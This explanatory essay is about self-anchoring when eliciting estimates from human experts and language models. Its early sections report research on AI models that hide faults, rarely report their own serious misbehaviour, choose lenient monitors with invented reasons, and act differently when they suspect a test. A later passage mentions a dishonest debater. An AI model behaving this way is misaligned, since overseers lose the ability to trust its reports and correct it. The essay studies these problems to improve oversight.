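If models judge their own answers leniently by default, training might change that. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession, a separate report on whether it had done what it was supposed to do. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault. When it had lied or hidden a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

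Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the formats that present the work as the model's own, because the answer is still in the context. The OpenAI result therefore shows that a model can criticise an answer in its context, but not that the leniency has gone. To test that, a researcher would have to ask the trained model about the same answer in a fresh context and see whether it found more faults.

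In May 2026 Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, said, as a personal view, that models which deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, for instance through their written reasoning or "by them admitting to it". *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives less reason for confidence in admissions. It tested reasoning models that could use tools to report their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. On average the models reported only about 16% of the cases that warranted it, and never the most serious ones. When instructed more strongly to use the tools, they called them more often but still reported no serious misbehaviour. When they did report something, they chose the least strict monitor and made up reasons for the choice.

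One study requested a confession after every answer, while the other left models to decide for themselves when to report. The low reporting rate in the second study is therefore a stronger argument against relying on models to volunteer reports than against asking for them. It also means that an overseer shouldn't treat the absence of a report as a sign that nothing went wrong.

### Do the questions give the test away?

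Answers might change or become more alike during an interview for reasons other than self-anchoring. People rarely ask an assistant ten questions in a row about its motives, so a model may infer from such a run that someone is testing it. It might then give the answers it predicts a well-behaved model would give. Those answers would agree with each other even if the earlier ones had no influence on the later ones.

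In AISI's October report, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs while working through the simulated scenarios. When the researchers asked afterwards what the purpose of the task had been, it identified an alignment evaluation in 45%. An interviewer can't tell from the answer whether the model had suspected this all along without writing it down or got the idea from the question.

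Newer Anthropic models took far fewer unsanctioned actions in these scenarios but more often suspected they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't say how much of the improvement was real.

Suspicion has since become more common. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, but if a model already suspects a test in nearly every run, a series of questions can't make suspicion much more common. Test awareness is then less likely to explain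 a change during the interview and more likely to affect every answer from the start.

It is also unclear how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator used tools that read a model's internal states. These readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

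Test awareness is a poor explanation for Khullar and colleagues' main result. A request to rate a patch looks at least as much like a test in a fresh context as it does in a follow-up, and the same follow-up produced little leniency when another model had written the patch. Test awareness is harder to rule out in long interviews, because the number of questions and the number of earlier answers grow together.

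A researcher could separate the two by changing what the model sees before the final question.

| What the model sees first | If earlier answers pull the final one | If the questions reveal the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No shift | No shift |
| Earlier questions, with its answers removed | No shift | Shift towards approved answers |
| Earlier questions and its own answers | Shift towards its answers | Shift towards approved answers |
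| Earlier questions and opposite answers | Shift towards the opposite answers | Shift towards approved answers |

The last two rows matter most because they differ only in the model's answers, as in Armstrong's experiments. Even this comparison has a weakness with current models. If a model's context contains answers it would never have given, the model may conclude that someone has edited the conversation, which strongly suggests a test.

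## Questioning procedures that reduce self-anchoring

An interviewer can reduce self-anchoring by keeping earlier answers out of the respondent's memory, the wording of later questions, or the choice of what to ask next. Wording is the easiest to fix, because the interviewer only has to ask the question without repeating the old answer. Choosing questions without using earlier answers takes more questions. Bisection narrows a range of 1,600 pairs of seabirds to 25 in six questions, whereas a fixed list with a question at every multiple of 25 would have 63. Memory is the hardest problem with people, and most remedies for human respondents try to weaken it or offset its effects.

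### Mixing questions and waiting

If the interviewer asks about seals and rainfall before returning to the seabirds, the ecologist is less likely to remember her exact figure. *Repeated Judgments in Elicitation Tasks* (Welsh, Lee and Begg, 2009) tested this with pictures of 100 to 300 circles. In one task, people gave a lowest and highest number for the same picture ten times in a row. In another, the ten repeats appeared scattered among 30 other pictures. The researchers used the middle of each range as an estimate.

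Averaging ten answers given in a row reduced the average error only slightly, from 31.9% for a single answer to 31.3%. With mixed questions, averaging reduced it from 27.8% to 23.5%. Averaging helps only if the errors differ, so this suggests mixing made the answers more independent.

The evidence is weak, because it includes only 36 people's results and the difference in error between the two tasks could be due to chance. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, reanalysed the data and reported p = .025, but their t value corresponds to p = .049 one-tailed and about .10 two-tailed. The instructions for the unmixed task also told people they could enter the same numbers each time, which may have encouraged copying.

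Mixing in other questions took 17 minutes instead of four. In a real interview those questions can be useful, since the agency may want to know about seals too, but estimates of other things can also act as anchors. Waiting has greater drawbacks. Vul and Pashler found that a second answer helped more after three weeks than immediately, but an agency may not have that long, and the ecologist may hear news in the meantime. Both methods also interrupt the ecologist's thinking, so her second answer may be more independent but less well informed.

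### Considering the opposite

An interviewer can also ask for reasons why an anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter showed each of them a ten-year-old Opel, telling some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that he thought it should sell for 5,000. He asked whether this was too high or too low, and then asked for the expert's own estimate. With half of the experts, he first said that a friend disagreed with the figure and asked for arguments against it.

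| Average estimate (marks) | After 2,800 | After 5,000 | Gap | Anchoring index (from averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Counter-arguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Counter-arguments reduced the gap by two-thirds. The friend's opinion is a weakness in the design, because hearing that 5,000 marks is too much is in itself a reason to give a lower estimate.

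In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after comparing them with 20% or 80%, which the instructions described as random numbers. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. The arguments moved the estimates in the direction they supported, whatever the anchor, but the gap between high and low anchors did not shrink significantly. Arguments therefore seem to influence estimates separately from the anchor, cancelling its effect only if they push against it with the right strength.

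Arguments against the anchor may have overcorrected for it in this experiment. Without arguments, estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one. With arguments against the anchor, estimates were 0.38 standard deviations lower after the high anchor, but each group had about ten people, so this reversal could be due to chance.

This is a problem for self-anchoring because the interviewer doesn't know whether an earlier answer was too high or too low. If the ecologist's 620 is exactly what she believes, asking only why it might be too high will probably lower it. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment. Asking for reasons on both sides is safer. It takes only a few minutes and can help even if she remembers her answer perfectly. But it doesn't prevent selection, so the interviewer has to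 ask for the reasons before an answer rules anything out. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports that debiasing methods in general are associated with weaker anchoring.

### Asking for a distribution instead of a point

Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 Americans about prices for a double room in Rome on a particular night. Most first said whether the average price was above or below a given figure, either $134 or $546. Some then estimated the average, while others drew a histogram of prices from $0 to $799.

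The high anchor raised direct estimates of the average by $189 compared with the low anchor, an anchoring weight of 0.46. It raised the averages of the histograms by only $80, a weight of 0.19.

The histogram itself may explain part of this difference. Its 16 price ranges were centred on $400, and people tend to spread their answers over whatever ranges they see. This would raise low estimates and reduce high ones even if the anchor were just as influential. The results fit this pattern. With the histogram, the average was $339 instead of $292 after the low anchor, and $418 instead of $481 after the high one. The histograms also described how prices varied between rooms, not how unsure people were about a single number, so the benefit may not extend to the ecologist's forecast.

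Anchors distorted the spread of the histograms as well as the centre. The average standard deviation was $151 with no anchor, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one. People also needed definitions, test questions and practice before they could draw a histogram.

Everyone did both tasks, estimating the average and building a histogram, in one order or the other. When people estimated the average first, that estimate fully accounted for the anchor's effect on their histogram. This fits with people building the histogram around their own estimate, but the anchor could also have changed a belief that shaped both answers. The gap in estimates of the average was $193 when people gave the average first and $145 when they built the histogram first. The reduction could be due to chance, but it gives an interviewer who wants both answers some reason to ask for the distribution first.

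### More-or-Less Elicitation

More-or-Less Elicitation (MOLE) doesn't ask the respondent for an estimate, so she has no figure to repeat. Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008) introduced it in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, and Welsh and Begg later simplified the calculation of the best guess. Their version has six steps:

1. Someone other than the respondent sets a range wide enough to contain any reasonable answer.
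2. A computer picks two random values from the range, and the respondent says which is closer to the truth.
3. She gives her confidence in that choice, from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain).
4. If she is certain, the computer removes every value that is closer to the rejected number. Otherwise, it leaves the range alone.
5. The computer repeats this with new random pairs, usually ten in all. Whatever remains is her range.
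6. For each choice she was unsure of, the computer starts at the rejected number and moves towards the chosen one by a fraction equal to her confidence. The average of these points is her best guess, leaving out pairs that lie outside the final range.

The table shows four choices by an ecologist whose median is 620.

| Pair | She chooses | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 1,500 | 500 | 100% | removes everything above 1,000 |
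| 450 and 750 | 750 | 55% | 450 + 0.55 × 300 = 615 |
| 550 and 950 | 550 | 80% | 950 − 0.80 × 400 = 630 |
| 200 and 700 | 700 | 87% | 200 + 0.87 × 500 = 635 |

If she stopped here, her range would be 0 to 1,000 and her best guess about 627. The original version used the same answers to build a distribution. After her choice between 450 and 750, for instance, it would add a weight of 0.55 to every value above 600 and 0.45 to every value below. At the end, it fitted a smooth curve to the totals.

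Because the pairs are random, her answers affect later questions only when she is certain. But a mistaken "100%" does the same harm as a wrong answer in bisection, because the computer never restores a value it has removed.

In the first test, students estimated the number of circles in pictures. Welsh and colleagues found that MOLE's ranges contained the true number 91% of the time, compared with 24 to 29% for three methods that asked for a range directly. The 91% is less impressive because MOLE's ranges were so wide, averaging 264 circles according to Welsh and Begg. Every picture had between 100 and 300 circles, so a fixed range of 100 to 300 would have been narrower and would always have contained the true number.

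The best guesses are better evidence, because they correlated at 0.64 with the true numbers, while direct estimates had almost no correlation. But this comparison probably overstates MOLE's advantage, because anyone can see that 300 circles are more than 100. In the experiment on mixed questions, single direct estimates correlated at about 0.4 with the truth.

That experiment also tested MOLE, which had an average error of 22.4%, about as good as mixing the questions. It took three minutes instead of 17. Welsh and Begg suggest that MOLE may work mainly because it gets people to judge the same thing several times without letting them repeat their earlier answers.

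MOLE did less well on general knowledge. Its ranges contained the answer 72% of the time, against 37 to 39% for direct questions, but its median error was no smaller. Each question also took about 90 seconds instead of 39 to 54. For some questions, the starting range ran from zero to twice the true value, which revealed the answer's rough size. When 158 oil industry employees forecast things like share prices and rainfall, MOLE's ranges contained the outcome 17 to 27 percentage points more often than ranges from direct questions. But the researchers set the starting range for the price of silver too narrowly, so some people could not have included the right answer.

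In *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, Clausen and Welsh (2018) asked 62 people whether an Australian football team would score less than a given number of points, between 20 and 300, and then asked for an estimate. These anchors correlated at 0.27 with direct estimates and 0.02 with MOLE estimates. But MOLE's average error was larger, at 46.3 points compared with 39.9 for direct estimates.

The method of calculating the best guess may explain the larger error. If someone expects a team to score 90 and the computer offers 180 and 260, the estimate from that pair can't be below 180. The random numbers therefore affect the result, and they may also hide an anchor's effect. They don't seem to have hidden all of what respondents knew, since MOLE's estimates tracked the real scores slightly better than direct estimates did. None of these experiments used a respondent's own earlier answer as the anchor,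 so MOLE's effect on self-anchoring can so far only be inferred.

### Fresh contexts, branches and copies

With a language model, a researcher can remove an earlier answer completely, but other things may disappear with it.

| Procedure | What the model still sees | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for every question | The question and any facts sent with it | Clarifications and earlier reasoning |
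| Same conversation, its answers removed | The user's earlier messages | Its side of the conversation |
| Branches from one saved state | Everything before the branching point | Answers in the other branches |
| Copy from before a particular answer | Everything before that answer | Anything it learned afterwards |

A fresh context doesn't prevent selection, and it can remove information that the model should use. If the user explained earlier that "pairs" means only pairs that lay eggs, the researcher has to repeat this in every prompt. Earlier reasoning is harder to carry over because it usually contains the answer.

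Removing only the model's answers keeps the user's explanations, but the user's messages may reveal those answers ("Why more than 400?"). A model that can't see its first answer may also give too much weight to someone who disagrees, as Gemma did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

Branching works well for questioning an agent after a task. The overseer saves the context when the agent finishes, then asks each follow-up question in a separate branch, so the agent's answer about the field notes can't affect its answer about the files it opened. Chat software already sends the whole conversation with every message, so 20 branches need not require more computation than 20 turns. But all the branches share whatever the agent said before the branching point. If the record already contains a false claim that the agent checked every entry, 20 answers that agree with the claim don't independently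 confirm it.

The overseer can instead return to the context just before the claim and question a copy of the agent from there. This idea comes from research on AI debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge. A dishonest debater can use a vague term and decide what it meant after hearing the objection. If the opponent can question a copy saved before the objection, the copy has to explain the term without knowing which meaning will be convenient.

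Two copies may give different answers just because models pick tokens at random, so the overseer should question several copies. Comparing copies also won't expose a lie that the model would tell every time from the same starting point. A copy of an agent still sees the agent's actions, and models may judge their own actions too leniently.

All these procedures make it harder for a model to detect and correct its contradictions. In separate contexts, a model might give "below 500" a probability of 30% and "below 600" only 25%. In a single conversation, it could detect that these can't both be right. A researcher can correct the figures statistically, but that won't reveal which one was mistaken. A better approach is to collect the separate answers, then show them all to the model in a new context and ask it to reconcile them. The researcher should keep both sets, because the reconciled answers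 may be more sensible but are no longer independent.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that a research team wants a model's distribution for next spring's seabird count, and wants to know whether a conversation would distort it. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Write a prompt containing the island's records, and use it in every session.
2. Ask for the probability that the count will be below 400, 500, 600, 700 and 800. Ask each question 50 times, always in a fresh context, and average the answers.
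3. Hold three-question conversations in which the model sees its earlier answers. Toss a coin to decide whether to start at 400 or 800. If the model's first answer is under 50%, ask next about a number 100 higher, and otherwise about one 100 lower. Always finish with 600.
4. Compare the answers about 600.

The table shows invented results for a model whose answers move a tenth of the way towards its previous answer.

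| Probability that the count is below... | Fresh contexts | Conversation from 400 | Conversation from 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7% | 7% | – |
| 500 | 21% | 19.6% | – |
| 600 | 45% | 42.5% | 47.7% |
| 700 | 70% | – | 71.8% |
| 800 | 88% | – | 88% |

The answers about 600 differ by about five points. The numbers 400 and 800 in the questions could have caused this gap by themselves, so the team repeats the conversations with the same questions but replaces each of the model's answers with a neutral line. If the gap disappears, the model's own answers caused it.

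How many conversations does this take? For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a rough rule is

runs per group = 16 × (standard deviation of answers ÷ difference)²

If answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 × (10 ÷ 5)² = 64 conversations from each starting question.

| Comparison | Difference to detect | Groups | Runs per group |
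|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 400 or 800 | 5 points | 2 | 64 |
| One starting question or fresh contexts | 2.5 points | 2 | 256 |
| Gap with answers visible or removed | 5 points | 4 | 128 |
| Start at 400 or 800, with yes-or-no answers | 5 points | 2 | 1,600 |

Comparing one starting question with fresh contexts takes four times as many runs, because each conversation is only about 2.5 points from the fresh answer. The 50 runs in step 2 are enough to estimate the distribution but not to detect such a small difference. Yes-or-no answers need far more runs because each one carries little information. To learn whether the model self-anchors in general, the team should spread the runs over many quantities, because extra runs on this question provide evidence only about this question.

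A team can hold 512 conversations with a model, but too few ecologists know the island to interview that many. For a single expert, a reasonable compromise is to use adaptive questions to choose a range and then ask a fixed list of questions within it. In the opening example, four bisection questions put the ecologist's median at 550 when it was 620. In a second interview, she could give the probability that the count will be below each multiple of 50 from 400 to 700, in random order. The two interviews would take 11 questions in total, compared with 31 for a fixed list with the same spacing over the whole range.

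Her earlier answers now affect the choice of questions only by setting the ends of the list, and 620 is well inside that range. She may still remember those answers, so the second interview should not follow immediately. If her median were 840, the list would not reach it. But she would then give "below 700" a probability well under 50%, and the interviewer would know to ask about higher numbers.
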